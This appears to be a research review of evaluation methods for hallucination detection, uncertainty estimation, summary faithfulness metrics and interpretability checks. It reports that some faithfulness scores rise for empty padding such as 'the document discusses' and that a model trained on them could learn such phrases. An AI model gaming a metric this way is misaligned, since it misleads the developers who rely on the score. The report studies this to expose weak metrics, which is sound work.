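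The paper also tested how well answer length alone detects hallucinations. These are the average AUROCs with the LLM judge's labels, when the models had seen five worked examples:

| Score | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Eigenscore (agreement between internal states) | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of several answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
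| Spread of lengths across several answers | 0.751 | 0.610 |

Semantic entropy beats the best length score for each model by only about 0.02. However, the spread of lengths isn't quite a trivial baseline. If a model's answers to the same question vary a lot in length, they probably vary in content too, which is close to what semantic entropy measures.

### Length as a real sign of error

These results also show that length can predict errors even with better labels. One reason is that longer answers contain more statements that could be false. If each statement has a 5% chance of being false, an answer with two statements has a 10% chance of containing an error, and one with twenty has a 64% chance. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a test of medical models on chest X-rays, a predictor that used only length reached an AUROC of 0.843. Adding the model's confidence, the type of question and one other feature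 raised it to just 0.858.

A score that follows length can therefore help a hospital decide which answers to check first, even if it measures little of what the model knows. To test whether a score measures what the model knows, researchers have to compare answers of similar length. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) does this on a dataset where one model's hallucination rate rose from 0.27 in the shortest fifth of its answers to 0.85 in the longest. Within each fifth, length was almost useless for predicting hallucinations, with average AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.57. The uncertainty methods showed no consistent dependence on length, and the paper concludes that length doesn't explain the performance of all of them.

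Length is only one feature of the text that a detector could follow. *PARALLAX* (2026) applies three checks to every detector with an AUROC above 0.85. The first resamples the test set to see whether the result is stable, and the second shuffles the labels to see whether the result drops to chance. A detector that follows a confounder would pass both. The third compares the detector with a baseline that uses only the text of the answer, and flags a possible artefact if the gap is below 0.05.

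Detectors that use a model's internal states can have a different problem, because a high average score could come from detecting incoherent text, which human readers can usually spot for themselves. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) tests several of these detectors on different kinds of bad answer. One, called matrix entropy, was almost perfect at detecting incoherent text. It also did well on the most severe factual errors in mathematics (0.92), but another detector did better on history and counting.

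### LLM judges and shared bias

Both critiques of ROUGE-L recommend LLM judges, which also make errors (discussed later with jailbreak success rates). These errors matter here if they correlate with the uncertainty score. Santilli and colleagues warn that they may if the same model judges the answers and helps compute the uncertainty. Style could be another shared bias, for example when a model states its confidence in words and the judge favours a certain way of writing.

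Shared errors might also inflate semantic entropy's results. The method uses a model to check whether two answers mean the same thing, and its evaluation uses an LLM judge to check whether an answer means the same as the reference. If both make the same mistakes about paraphrases, agreement between the score and the judge is weaker evidence that the score works. Nobody has shown that this explains semantic entropy's good results, but a check with human labels would test it.

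Human labels also have limits. The people who checked the 450 answers were told to ignore their own knowledge and decide only whether each answer was equivalent to the reference answer. If the reference answer was out of date, even a perfect annotator would reproduce its error.

### Questions with several right answers

A second problem, which even perfect labels wouldn't fix, is that semantic entropy can be high when a model knows the answer. Suppose someone asks a model to name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War. A well-informed model might say "Royalists" half of the time and "Parliamentarians" the other half. Both answers are correct, but semantic entropy is 0.69, the same as if the model split evenly between a true answer and a false one.

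Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, tested this with 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question has a single right answer, one has several acceptable answers, and one leaves out information needed to answer it. The three share a topic and a similar form, which makes it easier to attribute differences in the scores to the kind of question. The team tested 16 uncertainty methods on five models. They scored each method by how much discarding the answers it rated most uncertain improved the remaining set, on a scale where random discarding gets 0 and perfect discarding gets 1.

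All 16 methods did worse when several answers were acceptable. Semantic entropy, for example, fell from 0.589 to 0.429. Asking the model to state its own confidence was among the best methods for questions with one answer (0.611) and the worst for questions with several (0.262). The scores still carried useful information, but they partly measured how many good answers a question had. On questions with missing information, the methods failed in the opposite way, showing too little uncertainty when the model should have asked what the user meant. Goloburda and colleagues also cite work by Tomov and colleagues in which uncertainty methods performed almost at random on ambiguous questions.

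Better grouping of answers would fix some of this. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) points out that semantic entropy treats "in the 1920s" and "in the early 20th century" as different answers because the first implies the second but not the reverse. Another approach is to measure ambiguity separately. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) finds that a measure of the question's ambiguity helps to predict errors from uncertainty scores, though the trained versions of this measure need examples that people have labelled as ambiguous.

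### A rate that can rise while false answers fall

Some metrics follow their definition correctly and mislead through their name. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, publishes a "hallucination rate" from AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The denominator leaves out the correct answers. The rate is the share of questions that the model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer, when it could have admitted that it didn't know. The Decoder, a news site, reported a rate of 88% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. That doesn't mean 88% of the model's answers were false. The share of all questions that get a false answer also depends on accuracy:

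share of false answers = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

Suppose two invented models each get 1,000 questions.

| | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 800 | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| Model B | 300 | 210 | 490 | 30% |

Model A has twice the hallucination rate of Model B but gives 90 fewer false answers, so a user who picks B because it "hallucinates less" will see more of them. The formula also matters for real comparisons. The Decoder also reported that Gemini 3 Pro knew more facts than Gemini 2.5 Pro but had the same hallucination rate. If accuracy rises and the rate stays the same, the number of false answers must fall. The article described the rate as the share of false responses among all incorrect attempts, which would always be 100% if taken literally.

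The rate is useful because it separates a model's tendency to answer when it shouldn't from its knowledge. As The Decoder rightly says, a high value indicates overconfidence and not ignorance. When it launched the test, Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that tests with no penalty for wrong answers encourage models to attempt every question. Its main metric at the time was an index that rewards correct answers, penalises incorrect ones and ignores refusals. Model A would score about 68 on this index and Model B about 9, where zero means as many correct as incorrect answers.

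Even as a measure of overconfidence, the rate is hard to compare between models. Each model's rate covers only the questions it failed, and the questions a stronger model fails may be harder or more deceptive.

### Why classifiers miss unfamiliar inputs

Uncertainty scores for image classifiers are often also used for out-of-distribution detection, which means spotting inputs unlike those in the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the two most popular families of detection methods measure something else.

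Methods in the first family use the classifier's uncertainty about the label, for example by flagging an image if no class gets a high probability. The second family uses features, the internal numbers with which the network represents an image. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance from an image's features e(x) to the nearest class average μ, where the matrix Σ adjusts for how much the features normally vary:

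d(x) = min over classes c of (e(x) − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ

Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and then showed it dogs. The features of dogs overlapped almost completely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated unfamiliar from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. Telling cats from trucks and aeroplanes doesn't require features that distinguish cats from dogs, so the network's features largely lacked the information a detector would need.

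Label uncertainty can be high for familiar images and low for unfamiliar ones. A familiar photo that shows several objects can have several correct labels, so the classifier has good reason to be uncertain. Label uncertainty distinguished such photos from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only around 0.6. A classifier can also be confident about something it has never seen. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images, 14 models accepted, on average, more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones.

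Many researchers hoped to solve this by isolating the uncertainty that comes from a lack of training data. But adding familiar training data reduces that uncertainty, even though the model can still encounter unfamiliar inputs. In an experiment with another three-class model, detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse as the amount of familiar data increased.

The obvious fixes have drawbacks. Training a network to be uncertain about a set of outliers improved detection on most benchmarks, but lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar images. Adding a class for "anything else" worked only when the unfamiliar test images resembled the unfamiliar ones used in training. Larger models trained on more data did better, and Li and colleagues recommend such training to anyone who uses these methods. But even using the features of a very large vision model, a linear classifier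 given both familiar and unfamiliar examples couldn't fully separate the two. A more flexible classifier might have separated somewhat more of them.

### Noise in the data and ignorance in the model

Researchers often split uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, like the outcome of a fair coin toss, and more training won't remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, which more data could reduce. The distinction affects what developers can do. If a medical model is uncertain because it was trained on too few cases, they can collect more, but if the disease is unpredictable, they can't do much.

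A common method trains several networks and compares their predictions. It takes the entropy H of the average prediction, which measures total uncertainty, and splits it:

H(average prediction) = average H(prediction) + disagreement

The first term on the right stands for noise and the second for ignorance. If two networks both give a patient a 50% chance of recovery, the total is 1 bit and all of it counts as noise. If one gives 100% and the other 0%, the total is still 1 bit, but all of it counts as ignorance.

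Not everyone would accept the second verdict. *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) uses a similar case to show that definitions of ignorance conflict. If ignorance means disagreement, it is at its maximum here. If it depends on how many explanations are still possible, it is close to its minimum, because only two remain. A third definition depends on how close the input is to the training data, which can't be determined from the two predictions. The paper also cites 2024 experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues in which the estimates of noise and ignorance had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. At the top of that range, the two estimates rank inputs in almost the same order.

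Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, explain how ignorance can end up in the wrong column. A network that predicts a number often also estimates the noise around it, by learning how far its predictions are from the data. If its predictions are systematically off, the error is added to the noise:

estimated noise variance = true noise variance + (systematic error)²

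If the true noise variance is 0.01 and the model has a systematic error of 0.5, the estimated variance is 0.26, which is 26 times the true value. If all the networks in an ensemble make the same error, they don't disagree, so the estimate of ignorance stays low. Jiménez and colleagues found this pattern with artificial data. Where the curve was hard to learn and the data had almost no noise, the ensemble's estimate of noise was high and its estimate of ignorance was low.

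The second gap they identify is that disagreement within a standard ensemble doesn't show how the predictions would change with another sample of data. Every network trains on the same data, and only random choices, such as the starting values, vary. To measure the effects of both the data and the random choices, the researchers trained ten networks on each of 20 newly generated datasets. The predictions varied more than the ordinary ensemble had indicated. The researchers recommend treating estimates of ignorance as lower bounds.

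### A test with known uncertainty

Neither position paper could establish how well existing methods estimate ignorance in general, because real data don't include a true value for ignorance to compare against. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues avoided this problem in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (August 2026). They kept the inputs of 13 real tabular datasets but generated the target values from a known random process with known noise. They could then compute which functions were still plausible given the training data, and the model's expected error across all of them. The part of that error that didn't come from noise was the true value for ignorance.

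The 312 tasks covered three types of random process, four types of noise and two ways of sampling the training data. Across 17 methods, the Spearman correlation with the true values ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for ignorance and from 0.42 to 0.86 for noise. Two methods, SNGP-Het and VLGP, did best on both. They use Gaussian processes, which are statistical models whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. SNGP-Het combines a Gaussian process with a neural network, using a constraint (spectral normalisation) that helps keep dissimilar inputs apart in the network's features. A similar method without this constraint reached only 0.38 for ignorance, compared with 0.65 for SNGP-Het. Adding the constraint to four other methods that use a single network's features raised their correlations by 0.10 to 0.11, but it didn't help ensembles.

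Methods did better when the data came from a process like the one they assume, which may favour Gaussian processes in one of the three settings. But the best and worst methods were the same in all three. The test covers only predicting numbers from tables, so the methods that did best may not be the best for images or text.

The true values of the two kinds of uncertainty were themselves correlated, at 0.42 on average when ignorance was defined as the spread of plausible functions. A model learns less from noisy data, so estimates of the two should also be correlated to some degree. Compared with the true correlation, an ordinary ensemble's was slightly too low (by 0.07), while one tree-based method's, at 1.00, was far too high. Under the broader definition, which includes the model's systematic error, every method's correlation was too high. Wizgall and colleagues conclude that the problem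 is real but, at least on the narrower definition, milder than earlier work suggested. A low correlation also did not guarantee accurate estimates.

They also checked whether out-of-distribution detection is a good way to test estimates of ignorance, as many papers assume. They trained the models on white wines and used the estimates to pick out red ones. Most red wines have measurements far from those of white wines, and this test ranked the methods in nearly the same order as how well they estimated true ignorance. They then compared only red and white wines that were equally far from the training data. The two rankings no longer agreed, and SNGP-Het and VLGP dropped to AUROCs of 0.547 and 0.534, barely above chance. The best ensemble reached 0.666, although it had been worse at estimating ignorance about white wines. A classifier trained on both colours reached 0.954, so the measurements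 contained enough information to distinguish red wines from white.

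## Do summary faithfulness scores check facts?

Uncertainty scores are used to flag wrong answers without access to the right ones. Checking looks easier when a model summarises a report or answers a question from supplied documents, because the output can be compared with the source. Faithfulness scores, also called factual consistency scores, automate this comparison. They are supposed to measure whether the output contains only what the source supports.

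Being faithful to a source is different from being true. If an article gives the wrong date for an election, a faithful summary repeats the wrong date, and a summary that silently corrects it is unfaithful. Many researchers call these scores "factuality metrics" all the same. (Whether a model's written reasoning is faithful to how it reached its answer is a separate question, discussed later.)

### Four designs

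The first design uses an entailment model, a network trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (2022) describes one such metric, SummaC, which compares every summary sentence with every source sentence. Its simplest version keeps the best match for each summary sentence. A later version, SummaC-Conv, passes all the match scores through a small trained layer.

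Question-answering metrics generate questions about the text and check whether the answers found in the summary match those found in the source. One of them, QuestEval, gives 0 if the answers share no words and 1 if they match exactly, according to *FactPICO* (2024), a study of medical summaries.

Other developers train a specialised model, such as UniEval, MiniCheck or AlignScore, to do the whole comparison. AlignScore scores each summary sentence against the passage that best supports it, then averages the scores. The last design prompts a large language model. The ChatGPT-DA prompt, for example, asks for a consistency score from 0 to 100.

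Each design could work as claimed, but a trained network could also learn that sentences with many words from the source are usually supported, and score well without checking their content.

### How far surface features go

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested this possibility with a small neural network whose only inputs are a few surface features, so it never compares the claims in the two texts. The features are how many word pairs and names the summary shares with the source, how similar their sentence embeddings are, what fraction of the summary's words and sentences are new, and how much shorter the summary is. They trained the network to predict human labels of faithfulness and tested it on separate datasets. The first three columns below give AUROCs from the first version of the study. The last gives the Spearman correlation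 between each metric's scores and the predictions of a similar network, trained on the same features to imitate that metric.

| Metric | Documents | Summaries for a query | Dialogues | Imitation from surface features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuestEval | 0.816 | 0.804 | 0.581 | 0.52 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.813 | 0.840 | 0.531 | 0.66 |
| UniEval | 0.793 | 0.860 | 0.641 | 0.41 |
| MiniCheck | 0.864 | 0.900 | 0.742 | 0.56 |
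| AlignScore | 0.869 | 0.913 | 0.744 | 0.55 |
| ChatGPT-DA (with GPT-4) | 0.855 | 0.905 | 0.695 | 0.46 |
| Surface features only | 0.764 | 0.841 | 0.640 | – |

AlignScore did best on all three kinds of summary, but the surface features alone achieved 57% to 83% of its advantage over guessing. On dialogues, the surface features clearly beat QuestEval and SummaC-Conv and matched UniEval.

Ramprasad and Wallace acknowledge that these figures don't prove the metrics rely on surface features. Their network was trained on human labels, which gave it an advantage, and sentence embeddings are not entirely superficial. Even a perfect metric would correlate with word overlap if unfaithful summaries tend to use words that aren't in the source.

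The same fact explains how a metric can agree with people overall without checking facts. Suppose a source reads "The minister denied that the dam had leaked." The summary "The minister said that the dam had leaked" is false but uses almost the same words, while "No water escaped, according to the minister" is faithful but shares few of them. A metric that counts shared words gets both wrong. Now suppose such cases are in the minority. Of ten faithful summaries, eight stay close to the source's wording and two paraphrase it. Of ten unfaithful ones, eight contain words that aren't in the source and two reuse the source's words to say something false. If the metric only distinguishes high overlap from low, it ranks 64 of the 100 pairs correctly, ties on 32 and reverses 4. With ties counted as half, its AUROC is 0.80, slightly above UniEval's result on documents.

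Word overlap may be the best choice in some settings. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dusek and Mahamood (2025) had people check short hotel descriptions written by language models. Word overlap correlated with their judgements at 0.63, and often did better than more complex methods not built for this kind of text. In a hotel description, a word that isn't in the source may well be an invented amenity. Word overlap would be a poor choice for summaries of court judgments, where a missing "not" can reverse the outcome.

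### Easy, medium and hard summaries

In the final version of their study, published in 2025, Ramprasad and Wallace used the surface-feature network to sort the test summaries by difficulty. A summary was easy if the network labeled it correctly with high confidence. It was hard if the network labeled it incorrectly, unless the network's confidence was among the lowest 20%. The rest were medium.

All six metrics did best on the easy summaries. QuestEval and SummaC-Conv dropped sharply on the medium ones. The specialised models and ChatGPT-DA, which now used the smaller GPT-4o mini, dropped less there but also did poorly on the hard ones. UniEval, MiniCheck and ChatGPT-DA were the most robust.

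The network, which is a pure surface metric, must have an AUROC of 1 on the easy summaries and 0 on the hard ones, because the sorting guarantees that it ranks every pair correctly in the first group and incorrectly in the second. A metric that stays above 0.5 on the hard summaries must therefore use something that the network doesn't.

A drop on the hard summaries is more ambiguous, because mistakes in the human labels also collect there. Suppose 50 of 1,000 labels are wrong and the network is right about the facts 80% of the time, whether or not the label is correct. It will disagree with 230 labels, of which 40 (17%) are wrong, and agree with 770, of which 10 (1.3%) are wrong. Even a perfect metric would therefore appear to do worse on the summaries where the network and the label disagree. Some hard summaries are probably also difficult for people. The sorting is still easy and useful,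 since it shows how much of a benchmark a metric could pass on surface features, but finding out what a metric responds to takes an experiment.

### Corrections and harmless edits

Ramprasad and Wallace tested metrics on summaries that people had marked as unfaithful and then corrected with as few changes as possible. A valid metric should give the corrected version a higher score. They also had a GPT-4 model edit the unfaithful summaries without fixing the errors, for instance by paraphrasing, reordering sentences or adding the least relevant sentence from the source. These edits should barely affect the score.

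QuestEval did not respond meaningfully to the corrections. Most of the other metrics did, but adding an irrelevant source sentence often raised their scores at least as much as correcting the error did. MiniCheck and UniEval also tended to give lower scores when the new wording used a negation, such as "did not realize" in place of "mistakenly believed". Only ChatGPT-DA consistently distinguished corrections from harmless edits. The researchers only spot-checked the edits, so a few may have introduced real errors, but that can't easily explain why an extra sentence raised the scores.

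If a faithfulness score is the average support for each sentence, it is a poor guide to whether a summary contains a serious error. Adding a copied sentence that scores 1.0 to a false one that scores 0.2 raises the average to 0.6. That is reasonable as a measure of how much of the text is supported, but a model that pads its summaries with copied sentences will look more faithful while making the same mistakes.

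Some summary faithfulness scores can be raised with phrases that state no facts from the document. Ramprasad and Wallace found that the word pairs "the document" and "document discusses" were common in high-scoring summaries, so they scored the fragment "the document discusses" as if it were a summary. SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck scored it more than 0.2 points higher, on average, than the real summaries. A sentence saying that the summary was consistent with the document had a similar effect. Adding such phrases to real summaries raised the scores by 0.1 to 0.15.

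In one example picked to illustrate the effect, MiniCheck gave a false claim about water a score of 0.005 and a fragment that makes no claim a score of 0.98. Together they scored 0.49, the average of the two. The main fault in this case is the fragment's high score, which averaging then carries into the combined score.

On 115 summaries from known models, replacing the summary with one of these phrases raised scores three to eight times as much as switching from a small model to a large one. Adding the phrase to the summary raised scores about as much as switching models. A generic sentence about complex topics lowered every metric's score, so the metrics respond to particular wording, not to padding in general. The phrases had little effect on QuestEval and lowered ChatGPT-DA's scores, but replacing the summary with a disclaimer that interpretations may differ raised ChatGPT-DA's scores.

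No honest summariser would write only "the document discusses" as a summary, so these tests provide little evidence of how often the metrics misrank ordinary summaries. The tests matter more if a developer trains a model to raise the score, because the model could learn to use such phrases without being shown them.

### The five conditions of 2020

Researchers had proposed a more demanding test years earlier. Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020), in *GO FIGURE*, set five conditions for a factuality metric:

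1. Boundedness: scores should fall between that of an unrelated summary and that of a correct one.
2. Sensitivity: the score should fall as the number of errors rises.
3. Robustness: this should hold for different types of error.
4. Generality: the other conditions should hold for different kinds of text.
5. Human correlation: scores should agree with people's judgements.

To test how sensitive the metrics were to errors, the team inserted one, two or three errors into correct summaries of news articles and conversations, then correlated the number of errors with the average score. Some standard metrics failed this test outright. On one-sentence BBC summaries, ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, rose from 10.61 to 10.92 after the team added three errors that didn't involve names or other entities.

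Checking for generality would have revealed the weak results on dialogues in the table above, where SummaC-Conv was barely better than chance. Checking for sensitivity with real corrections would have revealed QuestEval's weakness, but checking with inserted errors might not have, because they were a lenient test. FEQA, another question-answering metric, had a perfect correlation of −1.00 with the number of inserted errors in BBC summaries, but on 250 summaries written by models, its correlation with real errors was 0.04, in the wrong direction.

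One reason is that each correlation is calculated from only three averages, so almost any steady decline, however small, gives a value near −1. BERTScore, which compares embeddings, also had a correlation of −1.00 on the BBC summaries, but three wrong entities lowered the score only from 83.76 to 83.21. An unrelated summary scored 80.08, so the drop from three errors was about 15% of the drop from using an unrelated summary.

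The larger gap is that none of the five conditions requires a score to stay the same when the facts do. "Robustness" here covers only types of error. Apart from the comparison with an unrelated summary, the conditions require convergent evidence (that a score tracks factuality) but not discriminant evidence (that it doesn't track something else). A word-overlap score can therefore meet most of them, since inserting an error usually replaces a word from the source. Gabriel and colleagues found that ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-3, which count shared sequences of two and three words, generally did well. The harmless edits and the padding test fill this gap. *GO FIGURE* comes closest to such a test when it remarks that an empty summary should score about 0, but it reports no experiment on this.

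Developers mostly validated their metrics on the fifth condition alone, by comparing scores with human ratings, probably because it was convenient. Public datasets already contained the ratings, and a single correlation or AUROC is enough to rank a new metric above an old one. The other conditions require new test data for every kind of text. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2025) have since returned to something close to the sensitivity condition. In *Can we trust the judges?*, they test metrics on correct answers that they gradually corrupt.

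### Language models as fact-checkers

Prompted language models are the best answer to these criticisms so far. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) found that they often correlate better with human judgement than other metrics do. ChatGPT-DA's results on the edited summaries are better evidence than this correlation, because surface features alone would not produce them.

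A language model may also judge a claim by what it already knows instead of by the source. Ramprasad and Wallace tested GPT-4o mini with Wikipedia articles and with altered versions that supported a false claim. Given an altered article, the model should score the false summary higher, since only that one is faithful to the article. It usually did, but the gap between its scores for supported and unsupported summaries shrank. It rated the unsupported summary higher in about 3% of cases, up from 0.2% with the original articles. The effect is small overall, but it is concentrated where people most need the model to rely on the source, such as when a document reports a fact that has changed since the model's training.

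The preference for familiar wording also persists. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) retested five leading evaluators on 11 datasets that included summaries and answers drawn from retrieved documents. It found them biased against heavily paraphrased text and text that drew on distant parts of the source. Reliance on word overlap would produce the bias against paraphrases, though paraphrases may also be harder to verify. These evaluators and GPT-4o mini date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may well do better.

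Godbole and Jia also found that the evaluators disagreed with each other and often misestimated how accurate a system was. This can happen even when evaluators have good average accuracy. Suppose 100 of a system's 1,000 answers are unsupported. One evaluator catches 70% of these and accepts 98% of the supported answers, while another catches 90% and accepts 78%. Each evaluator's two rates average 84%, but the first gives an error rate of 8.8% and the second 28.8%, when the true rate is 10%. A company could cut its reported error rate by more than two thirds by switching from the second evaluator to the first.

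Checking each statement against the source can also miss what the statements imply together. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) rearranged true statements into misleading stories. Both language-model judges and metrics that verify one fact at a time failed to detect the distortion. For example, if a report says that a bank failed and its director then resigned, a summary that reverses the order can suggest that the resignation caused the failure, even though both events happened.

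The definition of faithfulness would be a problem even with a flawless checker. A model that refuses every question scores 100% because it says nothing unsupported, as *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) points out in a study of questions about long documents. *GO FIGURE*, by contrast, would have given an empty summary about 0. When the researchers in the long-document study told models not to make anything up, ChatGPT-5-mini's faithfulness rose in just the conditions where it failed to find the answers. They recommend reading faithfulness only alongside the share of the requested information that a model retrieves.

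## Do explanations of a network depend on what the network learned?

Faithfulness scores can compare a summary with its source text. An explanation of how a neural network reached its answer is harder to check, because nobody knows in advance what the right explanation is. An easy way to catch some wrong explanations is to randomize the network's weights, the numbers set by training that determine how it turns an input into an output. This erases whatever the network had learned, so a method that claims to show what it learned should give a very different result. Researchers tried this on saliency maps in 2018 and on sparse autoencoders in 2025. Both times, the results of some popular methods or scores barely changed.

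### How a saliency map is made

A saliency map is a picture that claims to show which parts of an image mattered for a classifier's decision. Suppose a network gives a photo the score S for "bird". The simplest map shows, for each pixel xᵢ, how much S would change if the pixel changed slightly:

mapᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ

Pixels with a large gradient appear bright. If the bright pixels are on the bird, the user concludes that the network recognised the bird. If they are on the branch, the user concludes that the network relied on the background.

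Raw gradient maps look noisy, so researchers developed variants. One multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value. Integrated Gradients also does this, but first averages the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Guided Backpropagation discards negative gradients while working back through the network. GradCAM uses gradients at the last convolutional layer, which gives a coarser map. Guided GradCAM multiplies that map by the one from Guided Backpropagation. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) recounts that researchers compared these methods by eye, and that the variants made the maps look clearer.

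### Random weights and random labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests. For the weight test, they randomised a trained network's weights layer by layer, starting at the output, and compared its saliency maps before and after. For the label test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images. If a network trained on shuffled diagnoses produced the same maps of CT scans as one trained on the real diagnoses, the maps couldn't be explaining how scans relate to diagnoses.

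Plain gradients and GradCAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps stayed nearly the same even when every weight was random. In the label test, the map from Guided Backpropagation changed but still highlighted most of the digit, so a user could easily have taken it for a sensible explanation.

The methods that multiply by the input had mixed results. In the weight test, the outline of a bird was still visible in their maps after the team randomized several blocks of layers. The old and new maps still ranked pixels similarly if the team ignored the signs of the values, but the correlation fell to zero almost immediately when the signs were included. An invented example with four pixels of a handwritten digit shows how this can happen.

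| | Background | Background | Ink | Ink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient, trained network | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Map, trained network | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Gradient, random network | −0.1 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.3 |
| Map, random network | 0 | 0 | −0.6 | 0.3 |

Both maps show the ink and leave the background blank, because the background pixels are zero and multiplying by zero gives zero. The ink values differ slightly in magnitude, but both maps rank the pixels in the same order by magnitude. The signs, which are supposed to show whether a pixel counts for or against the class, are reversed.

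Guided Backpropagation's failure needs another explanation. Its maps look much like the output of an edge detector, a classical program that marks abrupt changes in brightness without a trained network. Adebayo and colleagues show how edges can appear in a network with a single layer, which slides a 3×3 filter over the image and adds up the positive responses. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights for the neighbouring positions where the response was positive. In an evenly coloured area, the pattern of positive responses is the same around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the pattern changes, and so does the gradient. This happens with any filter, including a random one. However, it also happens with plain gradients, which passed the test in deep networks, so it is only part of the reason Guided Backpropagation failed.

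### Did the pictures decide the result?

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object that the choice of task can make a method fail the tests. A standard picture of a handwritten digit has nothing to highlight except the digit. A correct map of a trained network will highlight it, and so might a map of a random network, because even random layers can represent shapes. The two maps could then match even if the method worked perfectly. In this report's terms, the task is a confounder. Many photos in ImageNet, the collection used in the 2018 tests, may have the same problem because they show one centred object.

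Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, each image combined two small photos, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. With Guided Backpropagation, the trained network's map highlighted the espresso, while the random network's map highlighted both photos. In another task, each picture contained a digit and sometimes an added shape, and the maps highlighted whichever one the network was trained to name. Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients both passed.

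This refutes the strongest reading of the 2018 results, that Guided Backpropagation doesn't depend on the network at all. As Chaszczewicz puts it, a failure concerns a particular combination of method, network and task. But I don't think the objection justifies using the method on ordinary photos. Someone who debugs a classifier with pictures of single objects would see nearly the same map whether or not the network had been trained, so they could infer almost nothing from the map about what the network had learned. The objection also doesn't explain why plain gradients changed on the same pictures where Guided Backpropagation did not. Yona and Greenfeld agree that nobody should explain a model with a method that doesn't depend on it, but they worry that, on carefully chosen tasks, the test may be too easy to help anyone choose between methods.

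### Sparse autoencoders and their scores

Language models are harder to picture. Their internal numbers, or activations, form long lists, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate these concepts. It rewrites each list of activations x as a weighted sum of directions d from a large dictionary:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

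Training keeps most of the weights z at zero. Researchers call each entry in the dictionary a feature, and say that it fires when its weight is above zero. A typical dictionary for a small language model has tens of thousands of features, of which perhaps a hundred fire at once. Ideally, each one stands for a single concept that people can understand, which could help researchers find signs of misalignment inside a model. (Classifiers trained to detect lying from activations are a different tool, discussed later.)

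Nobody can read so many features by hand, so language models describe them and then grade the descriptions. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of eight tests for sparse autoencoders, computes the resulting automatic interpretability score as follows:

1. A language model reads passages in which the feature fires, with the relevant tokens marked, and writes a short description.
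2. An LLM judge reads the description and 14 new passages. Ten are random, and the other four come from places where the feature fires.
3. The judge predicts which passages make the feature fire, and the score is the share of correct predictions.

If the feature fires in none of the random passages, a judge that always answers "no" scores 10/14, or 0.71, so a score of 0.8 is less impressive than it sounds. In the original 2023 method, the judge had to predict how strongly the feature would fire. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that asking only whether it fires, and using open models, made scoring about 150 times cheaper.

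### Good scores for untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the weight test to these scores. They trained sparse autoencoders on several versions of each model in Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. These included the trained model, the same model before training, and versions with random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. As a control, they fed the trained model random noise in place of each word, with new noise every time the word appeared.

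For each autoencoder, they scored 100 features, mostly by marking tokens in a text and having a language model judge whether they fitted the feature's description. In many settings, the AUROC was similar for trained and random networks, and for the largest model the curves overlapped. Only the noise control was near chance. The gap was larger for the smallest models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' (2023) earlier finding that such scores separated trained from random single-layer networks.

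The descriptions of random networks weren't necessarily wrong. One feature of an untrained network fired on the word "papers", whether the text was about abrasive sheets, student essays or vehicle documents. The description named the word, which is enough to predict where the feature fires. An untrained network can have such features because the same word always enters as the same list of numbers. Random weights scramble that list, but in the same way each time. If the network only multiplied x by a random matrix W, the result would still be a sparse sum:

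Wx ≈ z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂) + … + zₘ(Wdₘ)

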